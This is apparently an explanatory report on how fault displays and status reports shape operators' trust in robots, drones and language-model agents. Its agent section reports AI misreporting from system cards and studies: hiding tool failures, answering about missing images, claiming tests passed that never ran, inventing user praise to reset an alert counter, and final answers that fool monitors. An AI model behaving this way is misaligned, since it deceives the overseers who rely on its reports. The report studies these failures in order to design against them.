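If a fault message names the cause, the operator can work out which other parts of the system to distrust. "Lidar failed: struck by branch" gives her no reason to doubt the software, while "lidar failed: low supply voltage" gives her a reason to check everything on the same supply. The message should also say whether the fault is in the part or in the software that monitors it. After a false alarm, the lidar is fine, but she has reason to be wary of other warnings from the same monitor. The evidence for naming causes is indirect. In the Army's Autonomous Squad Member experiment, students who saw reasons understood far better why a resource had fallen, but the experiment did not test whether seeing reasons kept distrust from spreading to other parts of the system.

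Stating which functions still work has more direct support, because the drone experiment gave students much the same information as accuracy figures. The figures improved their trust ratings but did not stop the spread, and performance rose only slightly. Shaw describes a similar result in the earlier gauge studies. Such a statement is still worth making after a harmless fault, because *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process* found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it did not affect how well the plant ran. "Rear camera failed; forward driving unaffected" might prevent some of that loss. The designer should include the evidence, such as "brakes tested after the fault", and should leave out any function that could have been affected by the same cause.

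There is little evidence on how to show recovery. De Visser and colleagues note that, according to recent reviews, efforts to repair trust do not always work. A promise can also win unwarranted trust, as when participants in Perkins and colleagues' game briefly believed a failing robot's promise to improve. A display should therefore announce recovery only after a test that could have detected the original fault, as in "lidar cleaned; range back to 40 metres". It should also keep the fault in its history, since a lidar that has recovered three times in an hour is still unreliable.

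*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) points out that trust in a new technology is unstable at first and settles with experience. A fault in an operator's first week could therefore affect her trust in the system more than the same fault a year later, so new operators probably need the fullest account of what failed and what did not.

### When healthy indicators hide the faulty one

If an operator forms one opinion of the whole system, the healthy parts can also raise her trust in the faulty one. The table shows what would happen if she averaged the reliability of all the aids, with one 70% reliable and the rest perfect. People are unlikely to average so exactly, but they would err in the same direction.

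| Number of aids | Average reliability | Overtrust in the faulty aid | Undertrust in each healthy aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 22.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 26.25 points | 3.75 points |

As the number of healthy aids grows, the operator undertrusts each of them less and overtrusts the faulty one more. Research on system-wide trust has mostly focused on undertrust, but in a large system the overtrust could do more harm. Checking a healthy aid too often wastes a few seconds, but an operator who believes a faulty aid is 96% reliable may never check it. The uninformed students in the drone experiment came close to this level of overtrust, rating the unreliable drone about as highly as the perfect ones.

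A row of green lights can lead operators to put too much trust in the one subsystem showing yellow, which matters most when the mission depends on that subsystem. The display should list that subsystem first and show its reliability separately from any average. It can summarize the healthy subsystems in a single line, "eleven other subsystems working", so that they do not distract from the one warning the operator needs to act on.

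## Status reports written by language-model agents

A software agent built on a language model depends on tools much as a robot depends on sensors. The model itself only generates text, so to check a price or fix a program, the agent has to search the web, open files, run code or take in an image, and each of these can fail. If its search tool returns only errors, the agent has no information about today's news, just as a robot with a mud-covered lidar has none about the track ahead.

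When a language-model agent finishes a task, the same model that did the work usually writes the operator a prose summary. No fixed rule determines whether or where the summary mentions a tool error, so the error may appear in the first line or not at all. By contrast, an engineer decides in advance which measurement turns a lidar's status light yellow, and anyone can test that rule by smearing mud on the sensor's window. Even a robot's forecast of its own success comes from a fixed calculation.

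A missing input is also easier to overlook when a language model writes the report. A lidar with a cut cable sends no data, but a language model can fluently describe a photograph it never received.

### Errors, missing inputs and partial results

An agent may answer a question even though its tool has returned an error. If its web search fails, for example, it may give a months-old price for a spare part from its training data and not mention that the search failed. It may also report a partial result as complete. An agent that has to search 40 log files for errors might read 25 before the rest time out, then report that it found none.

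Agents can also invent an input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a case in which Fable 5.1 was assigned to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. The counter was a status report, so the reset would have suggested that somebody was responding to the alerts. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this general kind in fewer than 0.001% of the model's outputs.

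Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to correct the way a robot's software converts lidar readings to metres, check the formula against the manufacturer's data sheet, and run the tests. She forgets to attach the data sheet, and the test program fails to start. A poor report would be:

> Fixed the range conversion in line with the data sheet. All tests pass.

A good report would be:

> I changed the range conversion but have not tested it, because the test program needs a missing library. I received no data sheet, so I could not check the formula against it. I worked through the new code by hand, and it gives the right distance for the two readings in your message. It is not ready to install on the robot.

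The good report identifies what failed and what the agent did not check, and it limits the claim to two readings. The operator can also see that the next steps are to attach the data sheet and install the library.

### Tests with missing images and broken tools

Developers test for these failures by removing something the task requires and counting how often the model answers as if nothing were missing. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. An older model, o3, still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

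A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers tests of GPT-5.2 in three situations. In the first, images were missing. In the second, the model had to answer questions that required web browsing, but every call to the browsing tool returned an error. In the third, it received impossible coding tasks. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI counted as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

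| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The strict format included instructions such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. An integer cannot express "no image received", so a form that an agent fills in should include a value for missing data. The strict format does not explain everything, though, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient.

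OpenAI's launch announcement counted confident answers, while the later card counted any attempt to answer, and the prompts may have differed. These figures therefore don't establish that GPT-5.1 was nearly four times as bad as GPT-5.

Some of the coding failures came from tasks that did not match the code the model was given. In those cases GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI calls arguably benign because the model did not falsely claim success. An operator who had asked for a small repair would still want to read at the start of the report that the code she described was missing.

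The rates for real traffic and for the special tests have different denominators. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, a tool fails in 50 of them, and the agent conceals 9% of those failures. It then conceals about 5 failures, or 0.5% of all tasks. An operator who wants to know whether the agent would mention a broken tool needs the 9% figure. The 1.6% rate for real traffic doesn't measure this, because it also includes invented citations, overconfident answers and other problems unrelated to tools.

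In 2026 OpenAI began to include replayed conversations in its system cards. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model rewrite the final answer, and labels the results automatically. The test therefore resembles ordinary use more closely, but it includes few broken tools unless users often encountered them.

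OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, will misrepresent completed work about 30% less than GPT-5.5, based on a comparison of replays by the two models. The evidence is moderate. OpenAI used a lenient test of significance and did not correct for the number of comparisons. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations should remove some of that error. The replays also exclude conversations with images, so they cannot show whether the missing-image problem has improved.

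OpenAI found a clear example of a false report while monitoring its own staff's coding work. GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation. According to the monitor's summary, the model knew that it had not. The script had been given the expected answer, and the result did not come from the integral that was supposed to produce it.

In a test called Flaky Tools, OpenAI examined whether a monitoring program could detect misleading reports by GPT-5.6 Sol from the model's written reasoning alone. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, the model recognised that its tools were unavailable, and often planned workarounds or even planned to disclose the failure. The problem became clear only in the final answer, which might present unverified work as completed. A monitor therefore has to compare the final answer with what happened.

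Anthropic has run a test closer to the broken browser case. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that needed tools the model did not have, such as file access, and another 500 that lacked context, such as an attachment. A reposted press article, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 89.5% on prompts that request an unavailable tool. If that score is the share of prompts the model handled honestly, it failed on about one in ten. The reporters could not independently verify Anthropic's results.

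Anthropic's September 2026 card shows how often a model's final report contradicted what it had done during training. On a comparable set of tasks, an automated classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The real rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. The classifier might also miss a report that leaves out a failed search without contradicting anything.

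### How much of the work appears in the report

A report can be true and still leave out something the operator needs. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much coding agents leave out, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. For most sessions, they could compare the agent's final message with a log of every tool call, which the surrounding software had recorded without the agent's involvement.

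They used a language model to split each final message into separate claims, such as "edited the configuration file". They then matched each claim to at most one logged action, using file or command names where possible and a language model's help otherwise. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions.

For a second measure, they gave a language model only the final message and had it list the actions that the message implied. The list used six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. If the list has $r$ actions, the log has $n$, and $m$ of them match by type, the score is

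$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{r + n}.$$

The average score was 0.202. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this to mean that a reader can recover about 20% of the "action surface", their term for the range of actions the agent took.

Both results depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%, however well the agent chose them. The second score also differs from the share of actions recovered. For example, a report that correctly implies 7 of 59 actions, or 12%, scores 14/66, or 0.21.

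The researchers acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than a log. A developer probably doesn't need to hear about 30 file reads but does need to hear about one failed test run. These measures give every action equal weight, so they show that the reports carry little detail but not how often the reports leave out something important.

Developers also get little warning of trouble from how much detail a report includes. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

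Agents often departed from their plans during a task, abandoning 27.7% of their planned steps on average. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to describe the plan rather than the work it had done (rank correlation 0.55). Such a report has the same fault as an indicator that shows what a subsystem was commanded to do rather than its actual state.

Part of this correlation is built into the measures, however. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The report can therefore score as closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent departed from the plan. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that does not remove this effect.

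### A display written to be read

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that agents' status reports break an assumption behind theories of trust calibration, including Lee and See's. Those theories assume that a designer chose what the display shows and made it possible to check, whereas an agent's summary "was written to be read".

Designed displays can also be hard to check in use, as the 737 MAX's disagree alert was, but an engineer can test the fixed rule behind an alert, and the same rule will apply on every later flight. A language-model agent may mention a broken tool in one summary and omit it from the next, so one test shows only what the model wrote that time. Developers therefore need failure rates from many trials, and operators need some way to check each report they receive.

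Operators most need to check claims about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", which made up 32% of the claims in the study. In one session, the agent made that claim after only searching the text of the test files, without ever running the tests. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log showed no push.

The study does not establish how common such false claims are. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model rated 67% of these claims as supported, while the researchers rated only 36% as supported. Because the model accepted so many more claims than they did, the researchers rightly drew no conclusions from its overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The 36% is not a general rate either, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching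 rules could not settle.

### Logged status, training and linked claims

The software that runs an agent's tools receives every error they return, so it can display the tools' status without relying on the agent. It could print a status line above the agent's summary, such as "Web search: 3 calls, 3 errors. Log files: 25 of 40 opened. Tests: no run recorded." The operator would then see that the searches failed even if the agent did not mention it.

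The evidence mostly shows that this remedy is feasible. The software in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study recorded 355,942 tool calls from real work. But a call that returns no error can still return the wrong page, and a search of the test files would count as a success. In three user studies that the researchers cite, people also found basic records of actions cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. A log display could therefore increase overtrust if it makes operators feel they have checked the work when they have missed an error.

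Training can make the agent's own summary more accurate. OpenAI points out that models may learn to lie about finishing a task because training rewards them for appearing to finish. Suppose a model gets 1 point for an answer that the grader accepts, none for a rejected answer, and $c$ points for admitting that it could not do the task. If its answer has a probability $p$ of being accepted, answering earns more on average whenever

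$$p > c.$$

If a test gives no credit for admitting failure, a model can expect a higher score from even a wild guess. But with a credit of 0.9, where completing the task scores 1, the model would score higher on average by giving up on a task it had an 80% chance of completing. In tests where a developer has disabled a tool herself, she can avoid this trade-off by giving the credit only when the task needs that tool.

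The falls from 86.7% to 9% at OpenAI and from 0.59% to 0.18% at Anthropic show that newer models can do much better. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from rewarding admissions of failure, because the models differed in many other ways. GPT-5.2's results with missing images show that the improvement is not secure. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than the company's recent models to follow instructions to assert falsehoods that the model judged fairly harmless. An agent might therefore comply if its operator told it to falsely report that all systems were normal.

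A third approach links each claim in the report to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. "Edited the configuration file" would link to the edit, and "all tests pass" to the test run and its result. If the log contains no test run, the interface would mark the second claim as unverified.

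Several research groups have built systems that connect claims to evidence, but the study did not test whether these systems help operators judge an agent's work. It does show that automatic linking can go wrong. Simple rules settled 45.2% of the claims, often because a claim named a file or command, but the language model that judged most of the rest credited agents too readily. A designer should therefore show the linked action and not just a green tick. A developer who clicks on "all tests pass" and finds a text search can see that no tests ran. A tick from a lenient checker would make the false claim more convincing.

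## Testing whether operators judge capability correctly

An operator can misjudge what a system can do even when every line of its status report is correct. Developers can check the report against the sensors or the log, but they can only find out whether operators judge the system's capability correctly by testing them. The main rules on status reports mostly specify what a system must display and set no standard for how well operators must judge its capability.

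### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires an autonomous weapon's interface to "provide transparent feedback on system status" so that operators can make informed decisions about targets. The version it replaced, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), used "traceable" instead of "transparent". A panel of accurate component lights could arguably meet either wording, even if operators could not tell from it which missions the weapon was fit for. Paul Scharre's notes on the 2023 text, published by the think tank CNAS (2023), link another new clause, on technology that staff can understand and audit, to the difficulty of explaining deep learning systems.

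The directive also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended, it must stop or get more input from them. But a weapon could pass a performance test without anyone asking its operators what they had expected it to do. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles such as the supply robot and the inspection drone.

Its wording may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the order to 5 June and suggests it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

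Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to come with instructions that describe their accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 14 comes closer than the US directive to requiring that overseers judge the system correctly, but it does not require testing whether they do. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The articles do not apply directly to most cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules.

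One of those rules is UN Regulation 157, on cars that can keep their lane without constant supervision. The car must show the driver the system's status and any failure that affects it. When the driver must take over, the car must signal this visually and with a sound or vibration, and intensify the request within 4 seconds. If she doesn't respond, the car starts a safe stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. Taking the wheel in time shows that the driver noticed the request, but not that she knows what the car can still do.

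US rules require flight-crew alerts on large passenger aircraft to let the crew identify a problem and decide what to do, even when several alerts appear at once. The rules also require designers to limit false and nuisance alerts. A crew could identify every failure and start the right procedure, yet still misjudge whether the aircraft can stop on the runway ahead. The Qantas crew had to work out separately whether their aircraft could stop.

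In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended research into how to measure users' trust in autonomous systems, according to *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements* (Johnson, 2016). The Pentagon started a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. As part of this effort, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, live exercises and simulations, and created a survey about trust in AI weapons (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*).

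### A test with two kinds of fault

The following procedure tests whether a status report helps operators judge capability. It uses the inspection drone from earlier, which needs visual positioning under a bridge, where it cannot use satellite positioning.

1. **Choose missions with an agreed definition of success.** For the bridge inspection, this might be usable pictures of every girder and an undamaged drone. The missions should include moments when control passes between system and operator, because Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe actions by the operators of autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

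2. **Inject a fault that matters and one that doesn't.** Degraded visual positioning matters under the bridge, and degraded satellite positioning does not. Both should look equally serious on the component list, so that operators can't tell them apart by colour alone.

3. **Measure the true success rate.** Run the drone many times in each condition without any help from an operator. If it succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably within about 10 percentage points of 60%. It takes about 400 runs to halve that uncertainty.

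4. **Ask operators for a probability and a decision.** The question might be "Out of 100 inspections with the drone in this condition, how many would it complete without help?" The operator then chooses whether to let the drone fly itself or fly it by hand. Half the operators should make the decision first, because having to state a number may change what people do.

5. **Compare the report with no report and with a misleading one.** A separate group of operators should see each version, since a misleading report could affect how people respond to honest ones later.

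Most of these runs have to be simulated, because blinding a real drone under a bridge 400 times would be expensive. Mezzacappa and colleagues used data from a live exercise to build a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. This approach would let testers inject faults too dangerous to try in the field, but they would still need some real runs to check the simulated success rates.

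Operators may give careless or cautious numbers if nothing depends on them. Testers can reward accuracy by deducting points for each estimate. If $p$ is the operator's estimate and $o$ is 1 when the mission succeeds and 0 when it fails, the deduction is $(p - o)^2$. With a true success rate of $q$, the average deduction is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Since the operator controls only $p$, she loses the fewest points by stating the rate she believes to be true. If the drone succeeds 60% of the time and she says 85%, she loses an extra 0.0625 points per mission on average.

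The group without a report shows what operators can work out from experience and from watching the drone. In an invented example, this group estimates that a drone with degraded visual positioning will succeed 90% of the time, and the group with an accurate report estimates 85%. The true rate is 60%, so the report has corrected only 5 of the 30 percentage points of overtrust. A designer who tested only the group with the report might not realise how little the report had reduced overtrust.

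The group with the misleading report shows how far operators will follow an incorrect report. They might read "visual positioning working" while the drone wobbles and loses its place. If they still estimate 90%, they have trusted the report over what they could see. This is a realistic concern, because people in Conlon and colleagues' experiment tended to follow a robot's confidence labels even when the labels were random.

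### A small average error that hides large ones

Suppose the operators with the accurate report give these estimates:

| Condition of the drone | True success rate | Operators' estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Visual positioning degraded (matters) | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Satellite positioning degraded (doesn't matter) | 95% | 70% | −25 points |

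The average error looks excellent:

$$\frac{-5 + 25 - 25}{3} \approx -2 \text{ points}.$$

But the overtrust and undertrust have cancelled out. If the testers ignore the signs, the average is

$$\frac{5 + 25 + 25}{3} \approx 18 \text{ points}.$$

The operators also ranked the two faults in the wrong order. The visual positioning fault lowers the drone's chance of success by 35 points, but the operators lowered their estimate by only 5. The satellite positioning fault does not affect the drone's chance of success, yet they lowered their estimate by 20 points.

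Whether these errors matter depends on the operators' other options. Suppose an operator can complete the inspection by hand 80% of the time in any condition. She should let the drone fly itself when its chance of success is above 80% and take over when it is below. If she acts on the estimates in the table, she correctly lets the healthy drone fly itself but gets both other decisions wrong. With visual positioning degraded, she lets the drone fly itself and accepts a 60% chance of success instead of 80%. With satellite positioning degraded, she takes over and has an 80% chance of success instead of 95%. If she could succeed by hand only 50% of the time, the same errors would not change any of her decisions.

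Testers should report each condition separately, because even the average absolute error can hide a dangerous mistake. If the drone is healthy on 90% of missions and each fault occurs on 5%, the average error weighted by frequency is only 7 points. Nearly two thirds of that average comes from missions with a healthy drone, when the operator hardly needs a status report.

They should also calculate the absolute error for each operator before averaging. Suppose half the operators put the healthy drone at 100% and half at 80%. Their average estimate is 90%, only 5 points below the true value of 95%, but the individual errors are 5 and 15 points, which average 10.

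### Questionnaires, probabilities, takeovers and signal detection

Researchers have several ways to measure what operators think of a system, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How operators feel about the system | No score is correct for a given capability |
| Probability estimate | How capable they think it is | They may not act on it |
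| Takeover decisions | What they do | Workload, habit and confidence in their own skill also affect this |
| Signal-detection measures | Whether they distinguish missions that need them from missions that don't | It takes many decisions and a definition of when to take over |

A score of 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire doesn't show whether an operator trusts a drone too much if it succeeds 60% of the time. Questionnaires are better for comparing groups or tracking changes over time, but higher trust can accompany worse decisions, as it did in the first RoboLeader experiment.

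A probability estimate has a correct answer, so it should be the main measure of calibration. Together with the operator's takeover decision, the estimate also shows where a problem lies. Suppose the correct estimate is 60% and the operator leaves the drone in control. If she estimated 60%, the status report worked. If she estimated 85%, the designer should look at the report first.

Takeover behaviour alone, including summaries such as control proportion, cannot distinguish these cases. Measuring it is still essential, because an operator who gives perfect estimates but never acts on them will not prevent any accidents.

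Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate good judgement from mere caution. Let $H$ be the share of missions needing a takeover on which operators take over, and $F$ the share on which they take over needlessly. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

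A higher $d'$ means operators are better at telling the missions apart. A negative $c$ means they lean towards taking over, and a positive $c$ means they lean towards leaving the system alone.

Suppose that with one report, operators take over on 80% of the missions that need it and on 20% of those that don't. This gives a $d'$ of 1.68 and a $c$ of 0. With a more alarming report, the shares are 95% and 50%, so $d'$ is 1.64 and $c$ is −0.82. The alarming report makes operators more willing to take over, but no better at distinguishing the missions that need it. An evaluator who counted only missed takeovers would not notice this, because those fall from 20% to 5%. The greater willingness may still be worthwhile if a missed takeover is far more harmful than a needless one, though telling operators to be more careful might achieve the same thing.

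Zhang and colleagues also include brain activity measurements in their proposed toolkit for autonomous ships. These measurements could perhaps show that an operator is overloaded, but not whether her estimate of 85% should have been 60%.

### Twenty-two drone operators and two levels of accuracy

A change in a system's reliability does not always produce a measurable change in trust. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues wanted a reliable way to raise or lower operators' trust for later research. Twenty-two US Army operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones each flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator. They searched a busy civilian area for an important target and tried out a new aid that reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles. They had to check each position with the drone's camera and confirm or deny that a vehicle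 was there.

The aid's alerts were 90% correct for 11 operators and 70% correct for the other 11. After the mission, two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. Based on earlier studies, the researchers had expected a difference of about one standard deviation, but it was less than 0.2 standard deviations.

On two single questions, operators with the more accurate aid did agree more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it rather than themselves when uncertain. This is weak evidence for an effect on trust, because the full questionnaires showed no difference and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

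The study was also small. Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 participants, but pandemic restrictions interrupted recruitment. With 11 people in each group, the study had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large difference they expected, so the result doesn't show that experienced operators ignore reliability.

The operators may not have noticed how reliable the aid was. If there were ten alerts an hour (an invented number), one group would have seen one false alarm an hour and the other three. Each operator used only one version, so she had nothing to compare it with. A direct question, such as "How many of the next ten alerts will be correct?", would have tested this. The right answer would have been 9 for one group and 7 for the other. An answer of 8 from both groups would have meant that they hadn't noticed how reliable their version was. If they had said 9 and 7 but given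 similar trust ratings, the questionnaires may have been measuring something else.

Wilson and colleagues recorded how operators used the aid, including how often they clicked on its suggested targets, but they do not report whether the groups' behaviour differed. The operators with the less accurate aid could have used it differently even though their trust scores were similar.

The researchers also found that the aid's reliability affected trust more among tired operators. The gap in measured trust between the two aid groups was 5.02 for operators with high fatigue, 1.38 for those with medium fatigue and 0.41 for those with low fatigue. Dividing 22 people by fatigue and aid leaves an average of fewer than four in each of the six groups, so a few unusual answers could have produced this pattern. The operators rated their fatigue after the mission, so an aid that kept sending them to look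 at empty ground might have tired them.

Still, fatigue is worth including in a test of status reports. Most of these operators arrived at about six in the evening, after working more than 12 hours, and none would take part on a day off. Operators in the field may well be just as tired, and they need to be able to interpret the reports in that state.

### Whether correct reliance shows justified trust

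Operators pass the drone test if they leave the healthy drone alone and take over when its visual positioning is degraded. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, follow earlier work in treating trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They note that researchers typically test this by changing how trustworthy the system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Such a test can show that the change in the system affected what people did, but not that it did so through trust.

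An operator might, for example, follow a rule to fly by hand whenever the visual-positioning light is yellow. Under the bridge, she would make the same decisions as someone who understood the fault. To tell them apart, testers can use the same fault on an open-field survey, where the drone navigates by satellite and still succeeds 95% of the time. Only the operator following the rule will take over needlessly.

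According to Benk and Sokol, rules and routines are reasonable ways to manage uncertainty, and trusting an AI system is only one option among several. A simple rule may even be the best choice for a busy operator if it works on the missions she will face. But if she follows such a rule, her correct decisions are evidence that the rule works, not that her trust in the system is justified.

The misleading report helps to show what causes the operators' estimates. If their estimates follow the false report while the drone's condition stays the same, the drone's trustworthiness affects their judgement only through the report. This is unavoidable when they have no other information, and harmless while the report is correct. But if they can see the drone wobbling, their estimates should fall regardless of the report.

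Benk and Sokol's wider objection is that calibration makes sense only when there is a known correct answer, a stable standard to judge it by and a fixed set of options. They illustrate this with a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take before a storm. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The recommendation is right about distance, but the hiker has more to decide than whether to trust it, because she could also wait, turn back or ask somebody with more experience.

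The drone test avoids this difficulty by fixing the mission and giving operators only two choices. At work, an operator who reads "limited by dust" might wait an hour for the air to clear, or inspect only the outer piers, where the drone might succeed 90% of the time. Her estimate should not then be scored against the 60% for the original mission. Testers should therefore include some trials with a free choice, and record which mission each operator is estimating for.

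Benk and Sokol discuss a framework that defines appropriate reliance by comparing an operator's decisions with the best possible ones. They object that this works only once somebody has settled the options and the value of each outcome. The 80% threshold in the bridge example also depends on these being settled. That is acceptable for a bridge inspection that an operator repeats every month, but less so for deciding whether a damaged ship should enter a harbour, because the crew, the owner and the port may disagree about what counts as an acceptable result.

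They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that their alternative, judging how people make decisions rather than the results, is also difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully she made it. For a status report about a defined mission, comparing estimates with results is still the most direct test available, though it cannot show whether the operator chose the right mission.

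### Deciding whether the report is good enough

The designer should set the pass mark before the test, because it is easy to find a flattering average afterwards. For the bridge inspection, where the operator can take over with an 80% chance of success, the criteria might be:

- In every condition, operators' estimates are within 10 points of the true success rate on average, ignoring the signs.
- The fault that matters lowers their estimates by at least 25 of the 35 points that it should. The fault that doesn't matter lowers them by no more than 5.
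- No more than 5% of operators leave the drone in control when they should take over, and no more than 20% take over needlessly.
- Estimates and decisions are better with the report than without it, by a margin set in advance.
- Operators decide early enough for the drone to act on the decision.

These numbers are illustrative. The limits on wrong decisions differ because a crash under the bridge is worse than an unnecessary manual flight. The designer should reverse the limits for a mission where taking over is the more dangerous choice.

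The operators in the worked example would fail the first criterion in two of the three conditions, despite their average error of −2 points. They would also fail the second, because they reacted too little to one fault and too much to the other.

A small test cannot establish a low rate of dangerous mistakes. Suppose 22 operators each make one decision with the relevant fault, and all of them correctly take over. The true mistake rate could still be as high as about 13%, with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 5%, the designer needs 59 operators to make no mistakes. Testing 6 operators ten times each would give weaker evidence, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

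The test also goes out of date when the system changes. A software update that makes visual positioning more tolerant of dust could raise the true success rate from 60% to 85%, and operators who had learned to take over would then do so needlessly. The Department of Defense's directive requires weapon programmes to test changes made after the initial operational tests, and to watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. Makers of unarmed systems would benefit from doing the same.

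Johnson recommends analysing what operators need to know about each function before engineers design the interface in detail. If this analysis also lists the faults that operators must tell apart, the designer can test a paper version of the display with a few people long before the drone is ready to fly.

### Signs of failure in service

Operators behave differently after months of work than in a one-hour test, so the maker should keep looking for signs that the reports aren't working:

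- Operators take over as often after harmless faults as after serious ones.
- They dismiss alerts within a second or so, too quickly to have read them.
- They keep their own list of warnings to ignore, or phone the workshop before every flight to ask what a message means.
- Different operators give very different estimates after reading the same report.
- Mechanics find faults that must have affected earlier missions but never appeared in a report.
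- Missions that the system forecast at 90% fail far more often than one time in ten.

None of these measures is conclusive. An operator might take over after a harmless fault because her employer requires it, or dismiss an alert quickly because she has already seen the same one from another vehicle. A short interview after some missions can settle the question, particularly if the interviewer asks the operator to recall what she thought the system could do before she knew how the mission ended.

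Comparing forecasts with results is harder in service than in a test because operators intervene. Suppose the drone forecasts a 60% chance of success on each of 100 missions. Operators take over the 50 that look hardest, and the drone completes 45 of the other 50. Its 90% success rate makes the forecast look much too low. But if the drone would have completed only 15 of the missions the operators took over, the forecast was exactly right. To check, the maker can recreate those missions in a simulator and let the drone fly them alone.
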